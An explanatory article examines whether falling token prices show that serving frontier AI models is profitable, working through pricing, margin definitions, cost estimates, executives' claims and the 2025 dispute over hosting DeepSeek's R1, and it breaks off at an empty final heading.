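# Whether falling inference prices show that frontier AI is profitable, and why few cheap hosts serve the largest models

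## What is sold, who sells it, and what "profitable" can mean

Inference means running a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to answer requests. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell it by the amount of text their models process, and the price of a given level of ability has fallen steeply for years. Some observers conclude that running the most capable models, known as frontier models, is already profitable. Others reply that the companies charge less than their costs, or that they make a profit now but will lose it to competition. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "profitable", since a company can earn money on every request it answers and still end the year with a large loss.

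### Training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces in response to other text. To train a model, a developer passes enormous amounts of text through thousands of specialised chips and gradually adjusts the parameters to find good values. The developer also pays for many experiments that never become products. Most of this spending comes before the first sale, and it doesn't depend on how much the model is later used.

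Inference, or serving, starts once the developer stops changing the model's parameters. Each request occupies some chips for some time, so the cost of inference grows with use. Token prices are prices for inference, with no separate charge for training, so the developer has to recover the cost of training from the revenue left after paying for inference.

### Tokens and price lists

Sellers bill by the token, a piece of text a few characters long. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the official price list for its Claude models, gives a rough figure of four characters, or three quarters of an English word, per token. The figure is only approximate because developers split text differently, so the same paragraph can take more tokens on one model than on another. According to the *Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that measures the ability, speed and price of models, it compares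 speeds in one common token, while prices generally refer to each model's own tokens.

A price list usually has three main rates per million tokens. For Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most coding and office work, they are $4 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $20 for output. Input is everything the customer sends, including any documents and the conversation so far. Output is everything the model writes. Many current models work through a problem in "reasoning" tokens before answering, and these count as output even if the customer never sees them.

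Cached input is text that the seller has recently processed and stored in processed form, so it doesn't have to repeat the work. This matters most for agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, because an agent rereads its whole history at each step and most of that history hasn't changed since the previous one. Anthropic also charges $5 per million tokens to store text in the cache for five minutes. Sending the same million tokens twice within that time costs $8 without the cache and $5.20 with it.

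Customers do not always pay the list price. Anthropic halves the input and output rates for Opus 5.5 if the customer can wait for a batch job and doubles them for a fast mode, so a million output tokens can bring in $10, $20 or $40. It also negotiates discounts with some large customers. Subscribers pay by the month, however much of their allowance they use, so list prices are a poor guide to what Anthropic earns per token from them. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the company-research firm Sacra, use-based charges brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions the other 21%.

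### Blended prices

To compare models by a single number, analysts average the rates into a blended price, and for that they have to assume a mix of tokens. An older convention, which Artificial Analysis used in an earlier version of its methodology, is three parts input to one part output. For Opus 5.5 it gives:

(3 × $4 + 1 × $20) ÷ 4 = $8 per million tokens

The company now assumes seven parts cached input, two parts input and one part output. The same price list then gives:

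(7 × $0.20 + 2 × $4 + 1 × $20) ÷ 10 = $2.94 per million tokens

No price changed between those two lines. The table below applies both mixes to some other models on sale in November 2026. The rates for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, come from *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The rates for OpenAI's flagship GPT-6.2 Astra and its budget model GPT-6 Luna come from Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running record of model prices on his blog.

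| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Blended, 3:1 | Blended, 7:2:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $8.00 | $2.94 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $16.00 | $5.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $16.00 | $5.88 |
| GPT-6 Luna (prompts up to 272,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.08 |

Real workloads can be far from either mix. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that output came to 0.97% of input in the benchmarking company's own tests of the model, or about a hundred tokens read for each one written. The research group Epoch AI priced a similarly input-heavy hypothetical request on Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, with 100,000 cached tokens ($0.05), 1,000 new input tokens written to the cache ($0.00625) and 1,000 output tokens ($0.025). The total was about 8.1 cents, of which cached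 input made up 62%. This fits Anthropic's remark, reported in Vonk (2026), *Claude Opus 5.5*, that cache reads account for most of the cost of coding and agent work.

The same request costs 4.5 cents at Opus 5.5 rates. That is 45% less, although the headline input and output rates fell by only 20%, because Anthropic cut the cached rate by 60%. Spread over all 102,000 tokens, 4.5 cents is $0.44 per million. The same price list can therefore give $8, $2.94 or $0.44, so a blended price means little unless the mix is given with it.

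A price per token also leaves out how many tokens a model needs to finish a job. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real software project. Franzen reports that in Anthropic's own runs, Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task at its "High" effort setting. Opus 5.5 has half the input and output prices, but at its "Max" setting it averaged $12.82 per task for a nearly identical score.

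### Developers, hosts and the size of models

Only the developer of a closed model and its licensed partners can serve it, because the developer keeps the parameters private. The price-comparison page *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists eight providers for OpenAI's flagship, but these are regional and high-speed versions from OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock. All three charge $8 and $40 at the standard rate. A customer who finds that too expensive can switch to another model, but no independent company sells this one.

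The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model, subject to its licence. A host is a company that sells access to an open-weight model developed by another company. For example, the American company Fireworks hosts Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Developers of open-weight models usually sell access themselves as well, sometimes before they release the weights. Moonshot began selling K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026 at $2 for input and $10 for output, and promised the weights by 4 November. A model sold this way is in practice closed until the developer releases its weights.

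Hosts matter to the argument about profit because they have no frontier model of their own to pay for. A host's price has to cover chips, electricity, staff and some return, so it seems to indicate what serving costs. How reliable that indication is depends largely on the model's size. Here, "frontier-size" means a model with about one trillion parameters or more, whatever its ability. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Sacra, but like most models of its size, it is a mixture of experts and uses only a small part of its parameters for any one token.

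The sizes of the leading closed models are not public. An article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, lists the parameter count and architecture of Claude Opus 4.5 as undisclosed. Willison (2026), comparing several models in August, gives 1.7 trillion parameters for one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek but lists OpenAI's Luna as "size unknown". Anyone who uses a host's price for Kimi K3 to estimate OpenAI's cost of serving Astra therefore has to guess Astra's size, one of the two quantities the comparison needs.

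### Three margins and a fourth test

A margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting some set of costs, so it depends on which costs are counted. For example, a firm with yearly revenue of 100 might spend 40 on computing to answer customers' requests, 20 on other delivery costs such as customer support and payment fees, and 70 on research, training and staff.

| Measure | Costs subtracted from revenue | Calculation | Result |
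|---|---|---|---|
| Serving margin | Computing that served customers | 100 − 40 | 60% |
| Gross margin | All costs of delivering the service | 100 − 40 − 20 | 40% |
| Operating margin | All running costs, including research, training and staff | 100 − 40 − 20 − 70 | −30% |

All three results describe the same firm in the same year, so people can quote correct figures whether they call it highly profitable or loss-making.

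Published figures do not always use these terms. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis of OpenAI's finances for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) use "gross margin" to mean revenue minus the cost of computing for inference, which is close to the serving margin above. They do not subtract the share of revenue that OpenAI pays to Microsoft, though they note that standard accounting would count it as a cost of sales. With Anthropic, the risk is subtracting too much. The company reports a single expense for computing and infrastructure, and Sacra warns that it covers more than serving customers, so it cannot be used to calculate a gross margin.

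A firm's serving margin also depends on how it accounts for free users. Suppose that 10 of the invented firm's 40 units of computing go to people who pay nothing. If the firm counts all 40 as serving costs, its serving margin is 60%. If it treats the 10 as advertising, the margin on paid use is 70%, even though the computing is the same. The choice matters for OpenAI, which Sevilla and colleagues estimate spent between 40% and 50% of its inference computing in 2025 on free users.

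A fourth test, unlike the three margins, follows a single model through its life and asks whether it earns back its development cost before something better replaces it. If the invented firm spent 90 to develop its model and clears 60 a year from serving it, the model needs eighteen months on the market to break even. If a rival's release makes it obsolete after twelve months, the firm has recovered only 60 and loses 30 on the model despite a healthy serving margin.

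Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have suggested that their models pass this test, and that their companies lose money only because each is already paying for the next, larger model. Sevilla and colleagues applied the test to GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship from August to December 2025. They compared the roughly $2 billion that all of OpenAI's products earned in those four months, after inference computing costs, with roughly $5 billion of research spending in the four months before the launch. On those figures, GPT-5 did not earn back its development costs.

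The result depends on what counts as the cost of GPT-5, and they acknowledge that this has no clear answer. Research on earlier models contributed to GPT-5, some experiments failed, and part of what OpenAI learned will go into GPT-6. Counting more or fewer of these costs would change the result considerably. The test is still useful because it accounts for how long a model stays competitive, which matters as much as how much it earns per token.

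### The argument in two steps

The disputed argument has two steps. The first is that serving a model must cost less than customers pay for it, because tokens of a given quality have become much cheaper, companies still sell them, and independent hosts offer large open-weight models at low rates. The second is that a company with this serving margin makes money, or will once it has enough requests, because each request brings in more than it costs.

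We can't infer a serving margin from prices if a seller charges less than its costs, or if prices fall for some reason other than cheaper serving. Suppose the invented firm halves its prices while usage stays the same, so revenue drops to 50. If better chips and software have also halved its computing bill, to 20, the serving margin is still 60%. If the bill is still 40, the margin is 20%. Customers would see the same prices in both cases. With a bill of 40, a 70% price cut would make the firm lose an amount equal to a third of its revenue on serving alone. Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model at $2 for input and $10 for output and, as Willison noted, announced in advance that both rates would double on 1 December 2026. Google is very unlikely to have expected the cost of serving Argon to double on the same day.

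A firm can lose money even when its serving margin is large and undisputed. The invented firm keeps 60% of its revenue after computing costs but loses 30% overall. After all delivery costs it keeps 40 of every 100 in revenue, so it would break even at revenue of 175 if research, training and staff still cost 70. If that spending instead rises in proportion to sales, the operating margin stays at minus 30% however large the firm becomes.

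If one step fails, the other may still hold. Even if prices are poor evidence of a serving margin, the margin may exist, and a company's accounts could establish it. Those who think that companies sell below cost dispute the step from prices to a serving margin. Those who expect competition to take the profit accept that the margin exists today, but doubt that it will last long enough to pay for the research behind the models.

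## The view that prices already show serving models to be profitable

People who hold this view argue that outsiders don't need to see a developer's accounts to tell that serving models is profitable. They estimate the cost of producing a token, either from the price of chips and electricity or from independent hosts' prices, and point out that the leading developers charge several times as much.

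### An estimate from chips and electricity

Sean Goedecke's blog post *AI inference is obviously profitable* starts with a dense model of 70 billion parameters, which uses all of them for every token, unlike a mixture of experts. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 140 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of four A100s, data-centre chips that Nvidia launched in 2020. Goedecke assumes that the four chips together produce about 2 million tokens an hour, or roughly 550 a second, across all customers.

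| Item | Assumption | Cost per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Four chips drawing 400 watts each, at US industrial prices | $0.13 | $0.065 |
| Cooling | As much again as electricity | $0.13 | $0.065 |
| Chips | Four at $20,000 each, lasting five years | $1.83 | $0.91 |
| Total | | $2.09 | $1.04 |

Buying the chips accounts for almost nine tenths of the total. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini sold for $4.50 per million tokens, so if it cost $1.04 to serve, OpenAI kept 77% of the price. Goedecke therefore finds it plausible that the large developers earn the 70% to 80% margins they report on inference. Their stronger models cost customers three to six times as much as GPT-5.4-mini.

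The estimate leaves a lot of room for error. At $4.50 per million tokens, the four chips bring in $9 an hour when fully busy and cost $2.09 an hour, so they would break even if they were busy only 23% of the time.

Some of that room is needed, because Goedecke counts only electricity, cooling and chips. He omits the rest of the server, the network, the building, the staff and the interest on borrowed money. He also omits the time chips sit idle, although he argues that lightly used chips last longer. He leaves out the cost of reading input as well, arguing that a model can process a whole prompt in parallel and reuse much of it from the cache. That is reasonable for short questions but less so for agents, which may read hundreds of tokens for each one they write.

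The estimate's weakest point is the assumed size of the model. Goedecke guesses that a "mini" model has fewer than 70 billion parameters, in which case GPT-5.4-mini costs less than $1.04 per million output tokens to serve and the margin is wider. But the same method implies that OpenAI loses $0.54 per million output tokens on its newer budget model, GPT-6 Luna, which sells for $0.50. More likely, Luna is much smaller than 70 billion parameters, runs on far better chips than the A100, or both. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, so the estimate can show that a wide margin is possible at a given price, but not what the margin on any particular model is.

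Goedecke limits the claim to tokens sold at list price. He thinks monthly subscriptions with nearly unlimited use almost certainly lose money, since the same use of Anthropic's coding tool would cost about ten times as much at list prices. He also accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic may be unprofitable as companies. If they went bankrupt, he argues, whoever bought the rights to their models could keep selling access at a profit, because the buyer would not have to pay for training.

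### The argument from independent hosts

Goedecke's second argument needs no assumptions about chips. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so hosts compete with it to sell them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro costs about 87 cents per million output tokens, which Goedecke takes to be close to the cost of serving it. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Hosts sell the same model, which anyone can download. A host that charges far more than its costs will lose customers to one that charges less.
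2. Hosts have no research business to subsidise their prices. What customers pay has to cover the cost of serving them.
3. Hosts run at a smaller scale than the big developers. A big developer could therefore serve the same model at least as cheaply.
4. Closed models cost about as much to serve as the large open-weight models that hosts sell.

If all four hold, a developer that charges several times a host's price keeps most of the difference. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, 23 times the price of V4-Pro. If the two cost the same to serve, serving Opus 5.5 costs Anthropic about 4% of what it charges.

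Goedecke's use of DeepSeek involves some tension, because he cites the company's claim that it made a margin of a little over 80% on an earlier model, R1, which other companies could also download and sell. If that is right, competition had not pushed the price of R1 down to its cost, and V4-Pro may sell for well above its cost too. This would strengthen the argument, because if hosts charge more than their costs, serving costs less than their prices suggest, and the developers that charge more than hosts have an even wider margin. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) give some evidence that hosts do earn a margin. In *AI Value Capture*, an article for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, they write that margins at hosts such as Fireworks and Baseten are widening while their revenue grows very fast. The argument would fail if hosts were selling below cost, because their prices would then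 not set an upper limit on the cost of serving.

The argument also holds if closed models cost somewhat more to serve than open ones. If Opus 5.5 cost ten times as much to serve as V4-Pro, or $8.70 per million output tokens, Anthropic would still keep more than half of the $20. At 23 times the cost, it would keep nothing.

How much larger closed models are than open ones remains a guess. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, has 650 billion active parameters and that the larger Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion. Most open-weight models have about 50 billion, so Anthropic's models would use 13 and 26 times as many parameters per token. Even so, the post's calculation from hardware costs gives gross margins of 83% to 89% at Anthropic's prices. Because the sizes are guesses and the hardware costs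 are estimates, this is weak evidence about Anthropic, but it suggests that closed models could be far larger than open ones and still have wide margins.

### What Altman and Amodei claim

The heads of the two largest specialist AI companies say much the same about their own businesses. According to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025), Altman told reporters at a dinner in August 2025, "We're profitable on inference," and said OpenAI would be very profitable if it did not pay for training. In a later interview quoted by Search Engine Journal, he said that inference revenue "eventually subsumes the training expense" as inference takes up more of OpenAI's computing. He added on a podcast in 2026 that even a modest margin would be enough if revenue reached trillions of dollars, according to 龙's Chinese-language *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

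Epoch AI's estimates for the last months of 2025 support Altman's claim that year that OpenAI made money on inference, but not his claim that it would be very profitable without its research spending. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that while GPT-5 was the flagship model, OpenAI had about $6 billion in revenue and spent about $4 billion on inference computing, including for free users, which is a margin of about 30%. After subtracting staff, marketing and office costs, they estimate a margin of about −5% even with research excluded, with a plausible range of −30% to 10%. On those numbers, OpenAI would have roughly broken even without its research spending.

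Amodei makes his case with invented figures. In a conversation in August 2025 with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, which Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, quotes, each model brings in twice what it cost to train, and each new model costs ten times as much as the last:

| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
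| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The losses grow eightfold and then tenfold, although every model that has reached the market has earned double its training cost. Dubach points out that this depends on customers being willing to pay enough for each improvement to keep the ratio at two, however expensive training becomes. The table also leaves out the cost of inference, which could change the results a good deal, although Amodei, who mentioned it, did not think it would change them much. With revenue at twice the training cost, a model makes a profit only if its serving margin is above 50%.

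Amodei included inference in a later version. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked how AI developers would ever make a profit. Amodei said, "Each model makes money, but the company loses money." In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, a serving margin of 75%. The model clears $2 billion after training, but the company loses $7 billion because it is spending $10 billion on the next model in the same year.

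His second reason for losses was that developers have to order computing a year or two before they know how much customers will want. In his example, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, so the company makes a $50 billion profit. If customers want only half as much, revenue drops to $75 billion and the company loses $25 billion, with the spare chips going to research. The serving margin is 67% in both cases.

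Amodei stressed that none of these numbers describe Anthropic. Of actual gross margins he said only that they were "very positive".

### Where the 70% figure comes from

The best-known estimate is that Anthropic's serving margin rose from about 38% to about 70% in a year. Wing attributes this estimate to SemiAnalysis in *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), an article from a venture capital firm, and notes that the figure leaves out free users and training.

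The rise is much faster in the original SemiAnalysis article of 1 May 2026. Nishball and colleagues write that Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current sales scaled up to a full year) had grown that year from $9 billion to over $44 billion, and that its margin on inference computing rose from 38% to over 70% "over the same period". Amodei had told Dwarkesh Patel that revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the beginning of 2026, so the period is about four months. These figures mean that Anthropic's revenue grew almost fivefold while its spending on computing for customers grew about 2.4 times, from an annual rate of $5.6 billion to $13.2 billion.

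The margins are outside estimates. The article doesn't show how they were calculated and refers readers to a model of token costs that SemiAnalysis sells. Dylan Patel, one of the article's authors, explained what is probably some of the arithmetic on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in August. *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes him as saying that computing costs $10 million to $15 million for each megawatt of power the chips use, and that Anthropic's revenue per megawatt is up to $50 million. At $50 million, the margin is 70% to 80%.

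SemiAnalysis raised its margin estimate to 85% in October, after Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale, according to 许, in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. Its analysts said that inference revenue had risen from about $16 million per megawatt the year before to over $60 million. If computing costs $10 million per megawatt, the margins are 37.5% and 83%, close to SemiAnalysis's published 38% and 85%. If it costs $15 million, they are 6% and 75%. The margin in late 2026 is wide under either assumption, but the earlier margin, and so the size of the rise, depends heavily on SemiAnalysis's assumption about chip costs. The match between its revenue and margin figures also isn't independent confirmation, since both probably rest on the same cost model. The filing itself is better evidence. Less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went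 on serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

Amodei's claim that each model pays for itself also depends on the starting point. If a model's revenue is twice its training cost, a 38% margin recovers 76% of that cost, while a 70% margin recovers 140%. The claim could therefore have been false at the beginning of 2026 and true by May.

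### How a margin can widen while prices fall

A margin can widen after a price cut only if the cost of serving falls by a larger proportion. Suppose a company charges $15 for a million tokens that cost $9.30 to serve, a margin of 38%. If it then cuts the price by 67% to $5 and the cost falls by 84% to $1.50, the margin rises to 70%.

This example uses real prices but invented costs. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1. For Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025, it charged $5 and $25. Nishball and colleagues believe that Anthropic's margin on Opus tokens still rose as it improved its software and replaced Nvidia's Hopper chips with the newer Blackwell generation.

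Their benchmarks suggest that an 84% fall in cost is easily achievable. Running DeepSeek R1, the best Blackwell system produced about 17 times as many tokens per chip as the best Hopper system. Each Blackwell chip costs only about 70% more to own and run, so each token costs about a tenth as much. Software accounts for a lot of the gain. On one type of Blackwell chip, output rose from about 1,000 tokens a second to about 14,000 after three changes: spreading the model over many more chips, using separate chips to process prompts and generate answers, and having the model predict several tokens at once. These results are for an open-weight model on well-tuned systems, so a developer that still runs many older chips will save less.

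Customers also moved from Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet models to Opus. According to Nishball and colleagues, this raised the average revenue per token even though the price of Opus had fallen. A company's margin can therefore improve partly because customers buy a different mix of models, which can't be seen from the price of any one model.

A higher percentage margin doesn't always mean more money. In the example, the company clears $5.70 per million tokens before the price cut and $3.50 after it, so it has to sell 63% more tokens to earn the same amount towards its research.

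## The view that prices are held below cost

Some people think low token prices reflect how much money investors are willing to lose. Sellers charge less than their costs to win customers early, investors and lenders cover the difference, and prices rise when that funding stops.

### PitchBook's estimate

Rolfes (2026) gives the most detailed version of this view in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, a note for the investment-data firm PitchBook. Rolfes estimates that a frontier model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens to serve, and compares the midpoint, $7, with list prices in July 2026.

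| Model | Developer | Output price per million tokens | Margin if serving costs $7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | $50 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $30 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | $25 | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | $12 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $6 | −17% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $6 | −17% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | $4.25 | −65% |

Rolfes and Goedecke therefore agree about the expensive models but disagree about the cheap ones, which Rolfes thinks lose money. Rolfes argues that output prices at the bottom of the market fell four- or fivefold in one generation of models, while the cost of serving falls only two- or threefold per generation. Better chips and software can explain part of the price cut, and Rolfes calls the rest a subsidy.

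Meta can pay for the price war with advertising revenue, and xAI can draw on the other businesses of SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. Rolfes writes that the money otherwise comes from private credit, a market of roughly $3.5 trillion in which investment funds lend directly to companies. The price war would then end when lenders ask for better terms.

If prices fall faster than costs, that shows only that margins have narrowed. A seller whose cost falls from $10 to $4 while it cuts its price from $25 to $6 still makes money, though its margin drops from 60% to 33%. Whether the margin is negative depends on the actual cost, and Rolfes uses the same $7 for every model, including those built to be cheap. At a cost of $6, the bottom of the $6 to $8 range, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 break even. The newer GPT-6 Luna's price of $0.50 is hard to reconcile with Goedecke's estimate of $1.04,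 and far harder to reconcile with $7.

The margins also leave out what customers pay for input. Rolfes's example of an agent's task has 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. Meta would earn 12.6 cents for it with Muse Spark, including 5.1 cents for output. At $7 per million output tokens, writing the output costs 8.4 cents. If the $7 covers only writing, Meta has 4.2 cents left for reading the input, and loses money only if reading costs more than $0.70 per million tokens.

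The evidence about borrowing is weaker still. Rolfes's main example is the $34.5 billion that Anthropic raised in bonds for chips, but by the same estimates Anthropic sells its models for several times what they cost to serve. A profitable company without enough chips to meet demand would also borrow to buy more. Rolfes accepts that an outsider can't tell from a price list whether a low price reflects efficiency or a subsidy.

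### The forecast of higher prices

If investors are covering part of the cost of AI, customers can expect to pay it themselves one day. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*, published in March 2026, compares AI companies with Uber and Amazon, which won customers with low prices and later charged enough to make a profit. Private investors may accept losses while a company grows, but shareholders in a listed company will want rising profits. May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer, told Axios that after the developers go public "they're going to raise prices because they have to".

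Axios reported that a developer effectively loses money on every complex query. Its evidence is mostly that OpenAI and Anthropic lose money as companies, but they could do so even while making a healthy profit on each request. The same article puts Anthropic's margin at about 40% in 2025, up from −94% in 2024. Microsoft reportedly sells computing to OpenAI below the market rate. If so, part of any margin OpenAI earns on serving its models comes from that discount, and the margin could shrink even if OpenAI's prices stayed the same.

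Since March, prices have moved in both directions. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reports that on 16 August DeepSeek raised its output price for V4-Pro from $0.87 per million tokens to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times. DeepSeek had begun preparing to list its shares, which fits the forecast. But it was also short of computing power, which it partly blamed for several outages that year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*. A company in that position can raise prices even if the old ones covered its costs, so the increase doesn't show that DeepSeek had been selling below cost.

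The rise does weaken one of Goedecke's comparisons, which took 87 cents as roughly the cost of serving V4-Pro. If $3.96 is closer to the cost, Opus 5.5 sells for five times the cost of serving V4-Pro rather than 23 times. Anthropic's margin would still be 80% if the two models cost the same to serve.

Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile cut their token prices. Anthropic, which has published its prospectus, charges 20% less for Opus 5.5 than it did for Opus 5. OpenAI halved its rates for GPT-6 Sol and Luna in October, according to Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026). Token prices may still rise, but so far the pressure has been on subscriptions.

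### Metered access, subscriptions and free use

A metered customer pays for every token, so heavier use raises both the seller's revenue and its cost, and the seller loses money only if its rates are too low. A subscriber pays a fixed fee for a usage allowance, so heavier use of that allowance raises only the seller's cost. Free users bring in only what advertisers pay to reach them.

The agent request priced earlier costs 4.5 cents on Opus 5.5 at list prices. A subscriber to a $200 monthly plan who makes 50 of these requests on each of 20 working days uses $45 worth. A reasonable guess is that a subscriber who uses the whole allowance gets $2,000 worth, based on Goedecke's ratio of ten to one between the value of the usage at list prices and the fee. That is about 44,000 requests, or one a minute around the clock for a month.

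| | Light user | User at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the month | 1,000 | about 44,000 |
| Value at list prices | $45 | $2,000 |
| Seller's result if serving costs 30% of list price | $200 − $13.50 = $186.50 | $200 − $600 = −$400 |
| Seller's result if serving costs 60% of list price | $200 − $27 = $173 | $200 − $1,200 = −$1,000 |

The subscriber at the limit gets $1,800 more usage at list prices than they pay for, but the seller loses less than that because list prices include its margin. It loses $400 if serving costs 30% of list price, or $1,000 if serving costs 60%. Profit from light users can cover these losses. If every subscriber were one of these two types, the plan would break even with 32% of them at the limit at the lower serving cost, or 15% at the higher one.

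According to Novaknown, Anthropic said the weekly caps it introduced in August 2025, aimed at people who ran its coding tool around the clock, would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. The plan in the example would make a comfortable profit with so few heavy users, but people who expect to use a model a lot are the most likely to pay $200 for it. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200 Pro plan because "people use it much more than we expected".

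Agents make this harder to manage, since one instruction can set off a long series of requests. On 1 November 2026, a user whose allowance for Grok Bot, SpaceX's AI agent, had run out four days early asked Elon Musk to reset it. Musk replied that the cost of serving the agent had been "unsustainably high" compared with what it earned (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users in October, twice as many as in September, and Musk had told analysts that they were using it more each week.

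SpaceX's AI division still made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter. Much of its revenue growth came from renting data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, and SpaceX can't rent out chips that are serving Grok Bot subscribers. Musk did not say whether his "cost" included that lost rent, but either way he admitted that a paid product did not cover its cost.

Other companies have the same difficulty. Osmonbekov reports that Mark Zuckerberg told analysts Meta's Muse assistant was costly to run and that he expected to make it ten times more efficient within a year. Adam Fry, who heads ChatGPT's consumer business, said OpenAI's always-on assistants, called Dots, are "on the compute heavy side". Forlini (2026) reports in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* that OpenAI offers Dots only to Pro subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month, and now sends some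 of the assistants' tasks to a smaller model.

A seller can raise the effective price of a subscription by shrinking its allowance. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would halve the allowance on its $200 plan from 30 October and add a $500 plan (Constantin, 2026, *A new renaissance of creativity*). After subscribers objected, it reversed the decision on the day the cut was due and announced that it was doubling the limits on all its Pro plans (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). By late November it was testing a single allowance for its Chat and Work features, so some heavy users may reach their limits sooner after all (Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*). The planned cut suggests that the $200 plan was expensive to serve, but the reversal suggests that OpenAI could afford the expense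 or feared losing subscribers more.

Free use is a subsidy, and a large one at OpenAI if Sevilla and colleagues are right about how much of its computing goes to free users. OpenAI has shown advertisements to free users since February 2026, so advertisers now pay part of the cost.

### The dispute over hosting DeepSeek's R1

Subscriptions can't explain a loss on metered sales, which is what Yang You alleged in early 2025. He is the founder of Luchen Technology, a Chinese company that hosted DeepSeek's R1 on Huawei chips. unwire.hk (2025), a Hong Kong technology site, gives his calculation:

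- R1 sold for 16 yuan, a little over $2, per million output tokens.
- A host that produced 100 billion output tokens a day would earn 48 million yuan a month.
- It would need about 4,000 machines with Nvidia's H800 chips, at a cost of 450 million yuan a month.
- It would therefore lose about 400 million yuan a month, and more if it had more users.

*Tech Giants Incur Hefty Loss by Integrating DeepSeek*, an English account (zhangxinyue, 2025), gives the cost as 4.5 billion yuan and the loss as 4 billion. Both are ten times too high, though the revenue figure is correct. With eight chips in each machine, a cost of 450 million yuan works out at about $2.70 per chip per hour, close to the $2 that DeepSeek assumed in its own accounts of serving costs, whereas 4.5 billion would work out at $27.

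The result depends almost entirely on how much text each machine produces. Yang You's figures imply about 290 tokens a second per machine, which makes the cost 150 yuan per million tokens, more than nine times the price. A software gain as large as the fourteenfold one that Nishball and colleagues measured on a newer chip would cut the cost to about 11 yuan, which is below the price. A host still learning to run R1 in February 2025 could well have lost money at the rate Yang You described, while a more experienced one made a profit on the same chips.

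Luchen announced on 1 March 2025 that it would end its DeepSeek service within a week. It gave no public reason, but insiders told the Chinese outlet Sina Tech that the reason was high operating costs, according to TechNode's *Luchen Technology becomes first to drop DeepSeek API over cost concerns* (2025). Around the same time, DeepSeek published a theoretical profit equal to 545% of its costs but said its actual revenue was "substantially lower", according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*.

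Yang You replied that DeepSeek's own app and website kept its machines full. He argued that a company that only sells access to the model needs another five times as much capacity in reserve to provide a stable service. This is a serious objection, but the reserve would not by itself cause a loss. DeepSeek estimated that a day's computing cost $87,072 and that a day's revenue at list prices would be $562,027. Six times the computing would cost about $522,000, so a host as efficient as DeepSeek that sold as many tokens at those prices would still come out slightly ahead. Yang You deleted his post and apologised after DeepSeek's supporters attacked him online, but that has no bearing on whether he was right.

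### How long a host can lose money

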